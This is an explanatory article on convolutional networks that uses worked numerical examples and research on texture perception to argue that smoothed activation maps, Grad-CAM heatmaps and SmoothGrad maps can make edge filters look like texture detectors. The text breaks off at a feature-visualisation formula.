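# Texture detection in convolutional networks: what smoothed activation maps show, and what they leave open about a feature's role

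## What do filter, activation map, texture and shape mean?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, most often used for images, that passes small grids of numbers, learned in training, over a picture and then over the results of earlier passes. People who study these networks often look at what one grid responds to and name it an edge detector, a curve detector or a texture detector. "Texture detector" causes the most trouble. A researcher may choose that name after seeing a strong response all over a patch of grass or fur, and people then tend to take it as a claim about how the network recognises things. Researchers have long disputed whether networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognise objects mainly by their surfaces, and the dispute is partly about words.

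### One filter on one image

*Convolutions for Images*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has an example small enough to follow by hand. The image is 6 pixels high and 8 wide. Its middle four columns are black (0) and the rest are white (1), so every row reads 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The filter is a single row of two weights, 1 and −1, and it moves along each row of the image one pixel at a time. At each position, it multiplies the two pixels beneath it by its weights and adds the products, which gives the left pixel minus the right one. Every row of the output is therefore 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0.

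The 1 marks the border where white changes to black, and the −1 marks where black changes to white. Elsewhere the two neighbours are equal, so the difference is zero. If you turn the image on its side, the output is zero everywhere, because this filter detects only vertical borders.

Deep learning researchers call this sliding multiply-and-add a convolution. Strictly, it is a cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first, but the difference doesn't matter when the weights are set by training. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, note that it differs from a general matrix multiplication in that only a few inputs contribute to each output and the same weights apply at every location. If the input has several layers of values, such as the red, green and blue values of a colour picture, the filter has a separate grid of weights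 for each, and the results are summed. A network layer normally has many filters, and each produces its own output.

A network then adds a constant, the bias, to each value and applies a nonlinearity, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With a bias of zero, the example row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The response to the black-to-white border is gone, and the network would have to learn a second filter with the signs reversed to detect it. A channel is the output of one filter over all positions, and many authors call it a unit or a neuron. Its activation map is the grid of values it takes on one image after the nonlinearity.

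Two more terms describe the geometry. Stride is the distance the filter moves between positions. For an input of width $i$, a filter of width $k$, a stride of $s$ and $p$ zeros of padding at each end, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

The example has $i = 8$, $k = 2$, $s = 1$ and $p = 0$, so the filter produces 7 values per row. A stride of 2 produces 4 values, the same as computing all 7 and keeping every other one. In this image, those 4 values are all zero because both borders fall between the remaining positions, where the filter is not applied.

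The receptive field of an output value is the part of the input that can affect it. For the two-weight filter that is two pixels. It grows with depth, since each value in a later layer depends on several values in the layer before. For a plain stack of $L$ layers, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

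where $k_l$ and $s_l$ are the filter width and stride of layer $l$. Three layers of 3-wide filters at stride 1 cover 7 pixels; if the first of them has stride 2, they cover 11.

The two-weight filter that detected the edge of a black rectangle also responds to one-pixel stripes. If every row of the picture is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, each row of the activation map after the ReLU is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The channel is active across the whole picture, and a little blurring would close the gaps and make it look like a texture detector. But the filter's receptive field is only two pixels, so its value at any position is the same whether the border there belongs to a stripe or a door.

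### "Stuff" and "things"

Vision scientists studied texture long before anyone applied the concept to trained networks. Landy and Graham begin *Visual Perception of Texture*, a review of research on human vision, with a photograph of zebras. The border between the sky and the trees is a difference in brightness, which a simple filter can detect. The border between one zebra and the next is harder to detect because the two animals have the same colours and the same average brightness. Along that border, black meets white in some places, white meets black in others, and in others black meets black, so nothing marks the border there. People still see a smooth, continuous edge around each animal. Landy and Graham suggest that it is as if the visual system could separate regions of "vertical stuff" from regions of "horizontal stuff".

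Texture here means a statistical property of a region, such as "predominantly vertically oriented" or "like wood grain". Landy and Graham take from Adelson and Bergen a distinction between "stuff" in an image, which includes texture, and "things", which include lines and edges. It resembles the distinction between mass nouns like "water" and count nouns like "mouse". In *The Plenoptic Function and the Elements of Early Vision* (1991), Adelson and Bergen had asked about the "substances" of vision rather than its atoms, and thought it premature to speak of discrete objects, even edges, at the first steps of visual processing. By this distinction, the two-weight filter responds to a thing. It also responds to stripes, which are stuff, because they contain many such things.

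Calling texture statistical leaves open which statistics count. The vision researcher Julesz first proposed that people tell two textures apart at a glance mainly by their dipole statistics. These count the pairs of grey levels at the two ends of a line segment of some length and orientation, placed at every position in the image. After researchers found counterexamples, he moved on to triples of grey levels at the corners of triangles, but researchers found counterexamples to that too. Landy and Graham cite a proof that the dipole statistics of a finite digital image determine the image, so two pictures that agree on all of them are identical. Julesz's matched textures agreed only in the statistics of the process that generated them, taken over all the images it could have produced. So a statistical definition separates texture from shape only if it uses a limited set of statistics.

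Experiments with letters give some idea of what people ignore. In a field of L's, people see a rectangle of X's without effort, but they have to inspect the letters one at a time to find a rectangle of T's. The X's stand out largely because of the scale of their pattern. Bergen and Adelson showed in 1988 that enlarging the X's until their dominant scale matched that of the L's could make the rectangle hard to see, even though the crossings remained. This is evidence against explaining the effect by a detector for X's or for crossings. The standard model of such judgements starts with filters similar to the one above and averages their rectified responses over a neighbourhood. This average is called local energy.

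### A working definition, and where it parts company

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines texture by "repetitive patterns, high-frequency local variations, and fine-grained surface details". It defines shape as the information in spatial arrangement and structural contours. Global shape is the outline of the object, and local shape is shape at the level of its parts.

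The experiments use smoothing to suppress texture. To suppress local shape, they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffle the squares, and for global shape they use a coarser 3 × 3 grid. The images are 224 pixels wide, so the squares in the finer grid are about 37 pixels across. In practice, texture is roughly what smoothing removes, and local shape is what survives the coarse shuffle but not the fine one.

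They also compute scores to check that each operation removes the right thing, and these scores show how hard it is to separate texture from shape. One texture score is local variance, the average variance of brightness within windows 11 pixels on a side. If a single border splits a window into 5 white columns and 6 black ones, the variance is 5/11 × 6/11, or about 0.25. A window of one-pixel stripes, with 6 white columns and 5 black, has the same variance. Their other texture score, the share of the image's energy at high spatial frequencies, does distinguish these two windows. The shape scores also respond to texture, because they compare brightness gradients before and after the operation, and these include the gradients along a dog's hairs as well as those along its ears.

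The statistical definition and this working one agree in many cases but differ in others. Fur seen from across a room, for example, is fine surface detail and is texture under both definitions. In a close-up, a lock of hair may be 20 pixels wide. Smoothing that erases single hairs leaves the lock visible, so under the working definition much of the coat is now contour. Under the statistical definition, it is still texture as long as the region contains many locks, because only the scale has changed.

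The definitions disagree about a row of windows on a façade. The row is a repetitive pattern, so it is texture by the wording of Burgert and colleagues. But if each window is 20 pixels wide, the row is local shape by their operations, because mild smoothing barely changes it and the fine shuffle cuts the windows into pieces. In Adelson and Bergen's terms, the windows are things because they can be counted, but the façade becomes stuff when the building is far enough away. Burgert and colleagues describe fields and residential areas in aerial photographs as texture-like, though a house seen from the street is presumably an object with a shape.

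They state that their definitions are operational and that the features are "continuous and interdependent", so perfect isolation is impossible. The differences between their definitions are not mistakes, but because of them a finding about texture in one study may be a finding about local shape in another. The terms can be defined in a way that depends less on pixel size. Texture is a property of an image region, given by the statistics of its local patterns, whatever their exact positions. Local shape is the arrangement of contours within a part of an object, such as an ear or a wheel. Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the layout of its parts. The row of windows can still count as texture or local shape, because how densely windows cover the wall is a matter of texture, while whether four bars form a window frame is a matter of local shape.

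### Three claims in one phrase

Even once texture is defined, "this channel is a texture detector" can mean at least three things: that the channel is active in textured regions (response), that it responds to texture and not to shape (selectivity), or that later layers use it as evidence of texture (role). An activation map can support the claim about response. It cannot establish selectivity without images that contain contours but no texture, and it contains no information about role, which depends on the weights of later layers.

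The claim about response can be true even when the claim about selectivity is false. For example, a hypothetical channel made of the two-weight filter followed by a ReLU responds throughout a striped shirt, but it responds just as strongly at each position along the edge of a door.

To test the claim about the channel's role, suppose that only one filter in the next layer takes this channel as input. The filter is five rows high, with weights of 1 down its central column and −½ down the columns two places to the left and right. On the edge of a door, the central column contributes 5 and the side columns contribute nothing, so the total is 5. Inside the one-pixel stripes, where every second column of the activation map is active, the central column contributes 5 and each side column contributes −2.5, so the total is 0. (At the outermost stripe, one side column is empty and the total is 2.5,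 a weaker response to the outline of the patch.) The network therefore uses the channel to find isolated contours, and the channel's activations inside textured regions cancel out. The claim about role is also false, even though the activation map on the shirt looked like convincing evidence for it.

A different next layer would reverse the conclusion about the channel's role. If a later filter averaged the same activation map over a 10 × 10 window, it would give 0.5 in the stripes and 0.1 on the door's edge. The channel would then serve as evidence of texture, even though its own weights and selectivity would be unchanged.

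Real channels deep in a network are harder to classify, because textures and objects occur together in photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on reading a network's computations from its weights, notes that a fur texture detector and a sophisticated dog body detector could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. Olah and colleagues call a later neuron that relies on an earlier one the earlier neuron's "client", which lets them describe how a feature is used as well as what it responds to. They also discuss the disagreement over whether networks learn anything beyond texture and local structure. They write that people often have trouble stating their exact views on this, and lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector".

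## Why does smoothing an activation map turn it into a texture measurement?

Measuring local energy takes three steps: filtering, rectifying and averaging. A channel in a convolutional network does the filtering, and its ReLU does the rectifying. Blurring the activation map does the averaging, so the blurred map measures texture even if the filter detects edges.

### The filter-rectify-filter model

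Landy and Graham describe the standard model of how people see texture, which has three stages. First, a small linear filter, such as a vertical bar, passes over the image. A nonlinear step then rectifies the output by replacing negative values with zero (half-wave rectification), dropping their sign (full-wave rectification) or squaring every value. Finally, a wider linear filter passes over the rectified values. Many models share this design, which is called the filter-rectify-filter model. Chubb and Landy nicknamed it the "back pocket model" in 1991 because texture researchers kept pulling it out of their back pockets to explain new findings.

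Landy and Graham illustrate this with an image that has vertical marks on the left, differently oriented marks on the right, and the same average brightness on both sides. The small vertical filter gives large positive values on a vertical mark and large negative values just beside it. These values cancel, so the filter's average output is the same on both sides of the border and only its variability differs. Rectification stops the cancelling, which makes the average higher on the left. The wide filter can then find the border by comparing the two sides. If the wide filter only adds up the rectified values around each point, its output is the amount of vertical "stuff" nearby.

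The rectification has to come between the two filters because two linear filters in a row are equivalent to a single linear filter. The average output of a linear filter is the average brightness of the image times the sum of the filter's weights. Malik and Perona (1990), in *Preattentive texture discrimination with early vision mechanisms*, use this to rule out any purely linear account, since people can easily tell apart some textures that have the same average brightness.

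Malik and Perona's own model can run on any greyscale image. It has 96 filters, made up of eight kinds (two round ones, and bars at six orientations) at 12 spatial frequencies each. Each filter's weights sum to zero, so an area of constant brightness produces no response. The model keeps the positive and negative parts of each output as separate channels, which gives 192 channels. An inhibition stage then suppresses weak responses near strong ones. The model smooths each channel with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights, and places the texture borders where a smoothed channel changes fastest.

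Malik and Perona added inhibition because averaging half-wave rectified responses can lose differences that people see immediately, such as the difference between a texture of bright bars and a texture of dark bars. Suppose a filter has the weights −1, 2, −1. On a bright one-pixel bar, its output is −1, 2, −1, and rectification leaves a single 2. On a dark bar, the output is 1, −2, 1, and rectification leaves two 1s. Both add up to 2, so the two textures have the same average response. Malik and Perona prove that this holds for every filter whose weights sum to zero, because the positive and negative parts of the output must balance, and reversing the contrast only swaps them.

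Inhibition solves the problem by removing the smaller peaks. In a trained network, the bias can have a similar effect. With a bias of −1, the bright bar produces a response of 1 and the dark bar produces no response.

Malik and Perona tested the model on pairs of textures that other researchers had already tested on people. Apart from one near-tie, the model ranked the pairs by difficulty in the same order as people. When they removed the inhibition stage, the pair that people had found second easiest dropped to a tie for last in the model's ranking. So averaged, rectified responses measure texture, but they don't fully explain how people see it.

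More recent experiments also support two stages of filtering. DiMattina and Baker (2021), in *Segmenting surface boundaries using luminance cues*, showed people discs whose two halves had different proportions of black and white dots, and asked which way the border slanted. In one experiment, they laid a faint step in brightness over the dots and told people to ignore it. A model with one stage of filtering couldn't explain how well people did this, but a filter-rectify-filter model could.

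### Local energy and the ReLU

When the wide filter only averages, the output of the model is local energy. For an image $I$ and a filter $F_k$, the local energy at position $p$ is

$$E_k(p) = \sum_q g(q)\,\varphi\big((I * F_k)(p-q)\big).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the rectifier, which may be $\max(0, r)$, $|r|$ or $r^2$. The weights $g$ add up to 1 and define the neighbourhood. They may be equal within a window or decrease with distance from its centre, as in a Gaussian. Engineers have used this measurement with many kinds of filter. *Filtering for texture classification* (1999) compares the main filtering methods, varying the filters but keeping the local energy step the same for most methods.

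A channel with bias $b_k$ has the activation map $A_k(p) = \max(0, (I * F_k)(p) + b_k)$. Smoothing it with the same weights gives

$$S_k(p) = \sum_q g(q)\,\max\big(0, (I * F_k)(p-q) + b_k\big).$$

If the bias is zero, this is local energy with half-wave rectification. Any other bias changes the level at which the channel starts to respond, but the form stays the same. In deeper layers, $I$ stands for the previous layer's activation maps, so the smoothed map measures how much each neighbourhood contains of whatever pattern the channel detects, such as an edge, a curve or an ear.

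### A worked example with 32 samples

In a row of 32 pixels, the first 16 alternate between 0 and 1, the next eight are 0, and the last eight are 1. This gives a patch of fine stripes, a blank stretch and a single step from black to white. The filter detects edges by subtracting each pixel from the one to its right, $x[i+1] - x[i]$. The table shows its output averaged over four neighbouring positions, with and without a ReLU.

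| | In the stripes | At the step |
|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 1, −1, 1, −1, … | a single 1 |
| Averaged, no ReLU | 0 | 0.25 at 4 positions |
| ReLU, then averaged | 0.5 at 13 positions | 0.25 at 4 positions |

Without the ReLU, each rise in the stripes cancels the fall next to it, so the average is zero except for a small remainder where the patch ends. Nothing cancels the step, so it stands out, and the smoothed output looks like that of an edge detector. With the ReLU, the falls are removed and the rises add up. The stripes now give a steady 0.5, and the step gives a brief response half as high. Someone who saw only this output would probably call the filter a texture detector.

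In the unsmoothed activation map, the step and each rise in the stripes give the same response, 1. Averaging alone makes the response to the stripes twice as large as the response to the step, because a four-position window contains two rises in the stripes but only one at the step.

Malik and Perona would not have used this filter, because they left out filters that are dark on one side and bright on the other. They had found no textures that needed such filters, and people have trouble telling apart textures made of mirror-image elements, which only these filters could separate. That is a claim about human vision, though, and the arithmetic of smoothing is the same for any filter. Liu and Wang (2002), in *A spectral histogram model for texton modeling and texture discrimination*, note that brain cells researchers often take for edge or line detectors also respond to gratings and white noise.

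### What averaging discards

Suppose one activation map repeats 1, 0, 1, 0 and another repeats 1, 1, 0, 0. Every window of four positions contains two 1s in either map, so averaging over that window gives 0.5 everywhere in both. Quite different images can produce these maps. With the same filter and a ReLU, the first map could come from the fine stripes above, and the second from a row of pixels that repeats 0, 1, 2, 1, which looks like broad, soft bands with more contrast.

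This loss is useful for measuring texture. Liu and Wang explain that filters sit at regular positions while the elements of a texture don't, so the response is patchy even when the texture is uniform. Pooling the responses evens this out. Their method keeps the histogram of each filter's responses (how often each value occurs) instead of the average. A histogram can separate the map 1, 0, 1, 0 from a constant 0.5, which has the same average, but not from 1, 1, 0, 0, which has the same number of 1s and 0s. To tell 1, 0, 1, 0 from 1, 1, 0, 0, you need a measurement that depends on which values are neighbours.

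Landy and Graham describe an example of this in human vision. Researchers arranged two types of element in stripes in one region and in a checkerboard in the other. If a filter-rectify-filter model's wide filter matches the stripes, its output varies strongly in the striped region and weakly in the checkerboard, but the average output is the same in both. The model therefore needs another round of rectifying and filtering to find the border. The next layer of a convolutional network can still use the arrangement, because it receives the unsmoothed map.

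### How wide the window is

How much detail smoothing hides depends on the width of the window relative to the pattern's period, the distance after which it repeats. With equal weights, the average is flat when the window is a whole number of periods wide. The map 1, 0, 1, 0 has a period of two, so a two-position window gives 0.5 everywhere. On the map 1, 1, 0, 0, which has a period of four, the same window gives 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, and the separate bands remain visible. At widths that aren't a whole number of periods, a ripple remains, but it shrinks as the window grows. On 1, 0, 1, 0, a window of three alternates between 0.33 and 0.67, and a window of nine between 0.44 and 0.56.

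A wider window also makes the smoothed map favour texture over edges more strongly, and a wide enough one makes almost any edge filter look like a texture detector. In the 32-sample example, the smoothed map reaches 0.5 for both the stripes and the step with a window of two. With a window of eight, it still reaches 0.5 for the stripes but only 0.125 for the step.

But wide windows blur the borders between textures. With a window of eight, only nine positions in the stripes keep the full 0.5, and with a window of 16, only one does. Jain and Farrokhnia (1990), in *Unsupervised Texture Segmentation Using Gabor Filters*, also note that large windows measure texture more reliably, while small ones locate its borders more accurately. They set the window's size from the filter, using a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about half the period to which the filter is tuned. A filter tuned to a period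 of 11.3 pixels therefore gets a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 5.7 pixels. Malik and Perona chose 8, 12 or 16 pixels by hand, and list having to do so among the weaknesses of their model.

Landy and Graham report that in many studies, people's ability to tell textures apart didn't depend on scale, which suggests that in human vision, too, the wide filter grows with the small one. When software interpolates a small activation map up to the size of a photograph, it also averages neighbouring values, but the width of that averaging depends on the spacing of the map's grid, not on the period of the pattern.

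A smoothed map is still good evidence of a sustained response over a region. With equal weights, one isolated response spreads over exactly one window. If a smoothed ReLU map stays above zero for longer than that, the channel must have been active repeatedly, with no gap as wide as the window. In an image, the edge of a door produces a ridge as long as the door but only about one window across, so only a plateau much wider than the window in every direction shows that the channel keeps responding throughout the area. The height of the plateau is harder to interpret, since many weak responses and a few strong ones can have the same average.

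### Networks that average on purpose

In *Using Filter Banks in Convolutional Neural Networks for Texture Classification*, Andrearczyk and Whelan (2016) built this kind of averaging into a network. Their Texture CNN is based on AlexNet. After the last convolutional layer, an "energy layer" replaces each activation map with its average over the whole image. The final layers classify the image from these averages, which contain no information about position. This makes the network much smaller. The version with three convolutional layers has 23.4 million trainable parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60.9 million.

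Discarding position did little harm to texture classification. On KTH-TIPS-2b, which has 11 texture classes, the three-layer version of the Texture CNN reached 73.2% accuracy and AlexNet reached 71.5%, both after pre-training on ImageNet. That lead is small, since results varied by around two points between splits of the data. On 47 classes of texture photographed "in the wild", AlexNet was half a point ahead. The loss was larger on the full ImageNet set, which has 1,000 classes, mostly objects. When both networks were trained on it from scratch, the Texture CNN reached 51.2% and AlexNet reached 57.1%.

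The version with a single convolutional layer is closest to the 32-sample example, since Andrearczyk and Whelan describe that layer as extracting mainly edges. Trained from scratch, with each channel averaged over the image, this network classified 28 textures with 89.5% accuracy in one dataset and 61 textures with 97.0% accuracy in another. So edge filters can measure texture well under controlled conditions. The same design reached only 20.6% accuracy on the textures photographed in the wild.

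Andrearczyk and Whelan also compared the average of each map with its maximum, using 28 classes of objects such as hammers and ambulances. With one convolutional layer, accuracy was 34.9% with the average and 24.1% with the maximum. With five layers, the maximum did better, at 67.6% against 54.7%. They explain that the fifth layer detects sparse features like a nose or a wheel. These may occur only once or twice in an image, so averaging dilutes them as it diluted the single step.

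### Making textures from averages

If averaged responses really measure texture, it should be possible to work backwards from them and produce a new image of the same texture. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with VGG-19, a deeper network trained to recognise objects. They summarised each layer by its Gram matrix. If $F_{ik}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $k$, the entries of the matrix are

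$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

The entry for a channel paired with itself is the sum of that channel's squared activations. Up to a constant, this is local energy with a window as large as the image. The other entries are large when two channels are strongly active at the same positions. Each sum runs over all positions, so shuffling the positions in the same way for every channel leaves the matrix unchanged.

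Gatys and colleagues made textures by starting with random noise and adjusting its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of an original image. Matching only the lowest layer produced something close to noise, while matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original. When the original was a photograph that wasn't a texture, the result kept its local pieces but lost its overall layout. Matching more layers kept larger pieces intact.

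The pieces survive because a layer contains many filters. A Gram matrix built only from the edge filter and its reverse couldn't distinguish the fine stripes from the broad bands. Adding a filter that subtracts pixels two places apart would separate them, because it gives zero throughout the fine stripes but responds to the broad bands. Averaging can therefore preserve information about arrangements that fit inside some filter's receptive field, though it tends to lose larger ones.

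The full model matches about 852,000 numbers per texture. Gatys and colleagues cut this to about 177,000 by using fewer layers, and then to about 10,000 by compressing the channels, with little loss of quality. They also matched only the average of each channel in five layers, a total of 1,024 numbers. The Texture CNN's energy layer computes the same kind of average, and matching these averages "already produces interesting textures".

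Averaging hides where a channel responded, but if a channel responds only at the image's border, its average still contains information about position. In one set of results, a yellow box near the bottom left corner of the source image reappeared near the same corner of the generated images. Gatys and colleagues traced this to channels that are strongly active only along the borders, possibly because of the zeros that pad the image.

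They also trained a linear classifier to name the object in a photograph from the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer alone. The correct label was among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the original network. A "texture measurement" can therefore contain information about objects as well as texture. The Gram matrix discards the layout of a layer's responses, but channels in a deep layer may detect parts of objects, and the average response of a wheel detector is still evidence of a car.

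Gram matrices are still used. *Multispectral Texture Synthesis using RGB Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) applies them to images with more than three colour bands, and *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses them to generate textures much as Gatys and colleagues did. The style-transfer images that researchers use to test whether networks classify by texture are also based on Gram matrices.

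### Does the texture come from training?

Gatys and colleagues reported that the method failed when VGG-19 had random weights, and concluded that trained filters were crucial. A year later, two of the three co-wrote a paper that contradicted that conclusion, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016). It used a single convolutional layer with a ReLU, no bias and random weights. The best version had 1,024 filters in eight sizes, from 3 to 55 pixels wide. Its textures often rivalled those from the trained VGG-19 and sometimes looked better, particularly for regular patterns like brick walls.

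They suggest that the earlier failure may have been an optimisation problem. The procedure that adjusts the pixels stops when improvements look too small, so they multiplied the error by ten million to keep it from stopping early.

They also checked the measurements without generating any images, by comparing the Gram matrices of ten patches from each of ten textures. The matrices were similar for patches of the same texture and dissimilar for patches of different textures. The random filters separated the textures about as well as VGG-19 did, while the raw pixel values didn't separate them at all.

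The generated textures are weaker evidence than they look. They varied less between samples than those made with VGG-19, so some of their apparent quality may come from staying close to the original. With 1,024 channels, a Gram matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, while a colour patch of 300 by 300 pixels has only 270,000 values, so matching the matrix may leave little freedom to produce a different image. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues mention that some deeper random networks reproduced the original exactly. The patch comparison doesn't have this weakness, since it involves no generated images.

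These results concern many channels together, so they don't show that a single random channel is as informative as a trained one. Still, they mean that a texture-like response after averaging isn't by itself evidence of anything the network learned. To attribute such a response to training, a researcher needs a comparison, most obviously with maps from the same network with random weights, smoothed in the same way.

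## Where does smoothing enter the pictures that researchers read?

To compare two smoothed maps fairly, a researcher has to know where the smoothing in each came from. Some happens inside the network, some when software enlarges a small map to the size of a photograph, and some when people prepare a figure. Only the smoothing inside the network changes what later layers receive.

### Pooling and stride

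Many networks shrink their activation maps between layers. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its average, max pooling keeps the largest value in the block, and a stride above 1 skips positions. If an edge filter's map of one-pixel stripes is 1, 0, 1, 0, average pooling over blocks of two turns it into 0.5 everywhere, and max pooling turns it into 1 everywhere. A stride of 2 leaves all 1s or all 0s, depending on where it starts.

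A researcher who sees only the map after pooling may think that the filter itself responded evenly. The map from before pooling shows that it responded in separate stripes. The next layer receives only the pooled values, though, so it can't recover the stripes from this channel.

### Enlarging a coarse map

By the last convolutional layer, a photograph 224 pixels wide has often shrunk to a map of 7 × 7 cells. Before laying this map over the photograph, software has to fill in values between the centres of the cells, which are 224/7 = 32 pixels apart. A common method is bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. Suppose one cell away from the border has the value 1 and the rest are 0. At a distance of $x$ pixels across and $y$ pixels up or down from the centre of that cell, the enlarged map has the value

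$$B(x,y) = \max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{|x|}{32}\right)\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{|y|}{32}\right).$$

The smoothed value is 1 at the centre, 0.5 at 16 pixels to the side and 0 at 32 pixels. A single number has become a blob 64 pixels wide, which covers about 8% of the image.

The blob marks the cell's position, not the pixels that made the cell active, because its width depends on the spacing of the cells and not on their receptive fields. For example, five layers of 3-wide filters with a stride of 2 shrink a photograph 224 pixels wide to 7 cells, each with a receptive field 63 pixels wide. One more 3-wide layer with a stride of 1 increases the receptive field to 127 pixels, and two more after that increase it to 255, which is wider than the photograph, but the blob is 64 pixels wide in all these networks.

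If the cell's receptive field is 127 pixels wide, a dog's ear 50 pixels from the cell's centre could cause the activation, but the blob might cover only the fur on the neck. Someone looking at the overlay would probably conclude that the channel responds to fur.

Even a plateau several cells wide may have a single cause. A small detail, such as an ear, can lie inside the receptive fields of up to a four-by-four square of cells. If the channel still responds when the detail shifts within the receptive field, one ear could activate all 16 cells. The plateau would show that the channel is active at all those positions, but not that the image contains a repeated pattern.

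*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) makes the same objection to bilinear enlargement, using a 14 × 14 map. It instead spreads each cell's value over a Gaussian that approximates the effective receptive field, the pixels that actually influence the cell. *F-CAM* (2021) criticises interpolation for ignoring the object's colour and texture, which leads to inaccurate boundaries, and trains a decoder to draw better ones. Sharper boundaries help locate objects, but if the decoder takes an outline from the colours in the photograph, a reader may mistakenly credit the original channel with detecting that outline.

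### Blur added for display

A researcher may also blur a map to make a figure easier to read. If the map contains activations after a ReLU, the blurred map measures local energy. The blur changes a map less if earlier steps have already smoothed it. Interpolation from a 7 × 7 map spreads each value with a standard deviation of about 13 pixels. Adding a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 16 pixels increases the total to only about 21, because the variances add. A full-resolution map from an early layer needs no interpolation, so the blur does all of the smoothing.

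Displaying a map in larger squares also hides fine detail. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) changed single pixels in 32 × 32 images and measured how much the output of each block of layers in VGG-16 changed. They displayed the maps in squares of 4 × 4 pixels. In the fourth block of layers, the maps for red, green and blue looked alike, so Miao and Matveev concluded that colour mattered little there and that processing was "focused on shape and texture". The similarity is some evidence about colour, but it can't be used to tell shape from texture, since a contour and a patch of fine stripes can look the same once each fits inside a square. Miao and Matveev write that the sensitivity maps don't support many firm conclusions.

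### Class-activation heatmaps

Grad-CAM is a method for showing which parts of an image support a particular class. It combines all the channels of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer. For a class score $S_c$ and a map with $Z$ positions, the weight of channel $k$ and the resulting heatmap are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{x,y}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

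The gradient $\partial S_c/\partial A^k_{x,y}$ measures how much the class score would change if the channel were slightly more active at that position. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over positions to get its weight, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part. The original short paper, *Grad-CAM* (2016), describes the result as a coarse heatmap. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) explains that the heatmap is coarse because software enlarges it from the last convolutional layer.

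Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients, it can highlight places that don't affect the class score. Suppose a channel is equally active in two cells of a 7 × 7 map, but only one of them affects the score, with a gradient of 0.98. The average over all 49 cells is 0.02, and Grad-CAM applies this weight everywhere, so both cells look equally important. In networks that average each channel over the image just before a final linear layer, this doesn't happen for the last convolutional layer, because the gradient is the same at every position.

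Adding up the channels loses information in every network. If an ear channel and a fur channel both have positive weights and are active in the same cell, the heatmap combines them into one number. A bright patch on a dog's coat is therefore evidence about where the support for the class came from, but it can't establish that the network used the fur's texture. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from this distinction between "where" and "what".

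The colour scale can mislead too, because software usually scales each heatmap to its own range. In an example from *Feature Accentuation*, this tones down the heatmap for a picture full of bananas and amplifies the one for a picture with only a faint trace of the feature, so the two can look much alike. The paper's remedy is to use one scale for a large set of images.

### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

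Another common picture shows the gradient of the class score for every pixel of the input. These sensitivity maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that people can't tell apart, and so proposed averaging it over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\bar M(x)=\frac{M(x+\epsilon_1)+M(x+\epsilon_2)+\dots+M(x+\epsilon_n)}{n}.$$

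Here $M$ is the sensitivity map for one class, $n$ is the number of copies, and each $\epsilon$ is a different sample of Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad averages each pixel's value over slightly different pictures, not over neighbouring pixels, so the map can stay sharp.

Averaging changes what the map means. A single ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, has a gradient of exactly 0 at $z=-0.1$. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to $z$, the input is positive about 16% of the time, so the average gradient is about 0.16. The smoothed value describes how the network behaves on images near the original, including those where units that were off have switched on.

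Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the image's range worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little further visible difference. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than two other methods, and it helped most when the object stood against a plain background.

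They also mention that the added noise might affect different textures differently. This matters for questions about texture because noise at 10% of the range can hide faint hairs while barely changing the dog's outline. A smoothed map that follows the outline may therefore partly reflect what survives the noise. They don't claim to know whether the original speckle is meaningless. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which still uses the method with about 50 copies, also leaves open whether the speckle encodes real features of the model.

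Some researchers multiply the gradients by the image to get crisper maps. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even if the gradients have no edge there. The stripes of a shirt can appear in the same way.

SmoothGrad maps also appear in the debate about shape and texture. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) rescales its maps to between 0 and 1 and applies a threshold to produce a mask of sensitive pixels. It also prints the original maps. How much the mask covers depends on the threshold, so an area that looks solid in the mask may be quite uneven in the original map.

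### Feature visualisation

In feature visualisation, a researcher creates an image that makes a chosen part of the network respond strongly. The procedure usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step while the network's weights stay fixed. For channel $k$, it looks for

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v;x)-\lambda R(x)\right],$$

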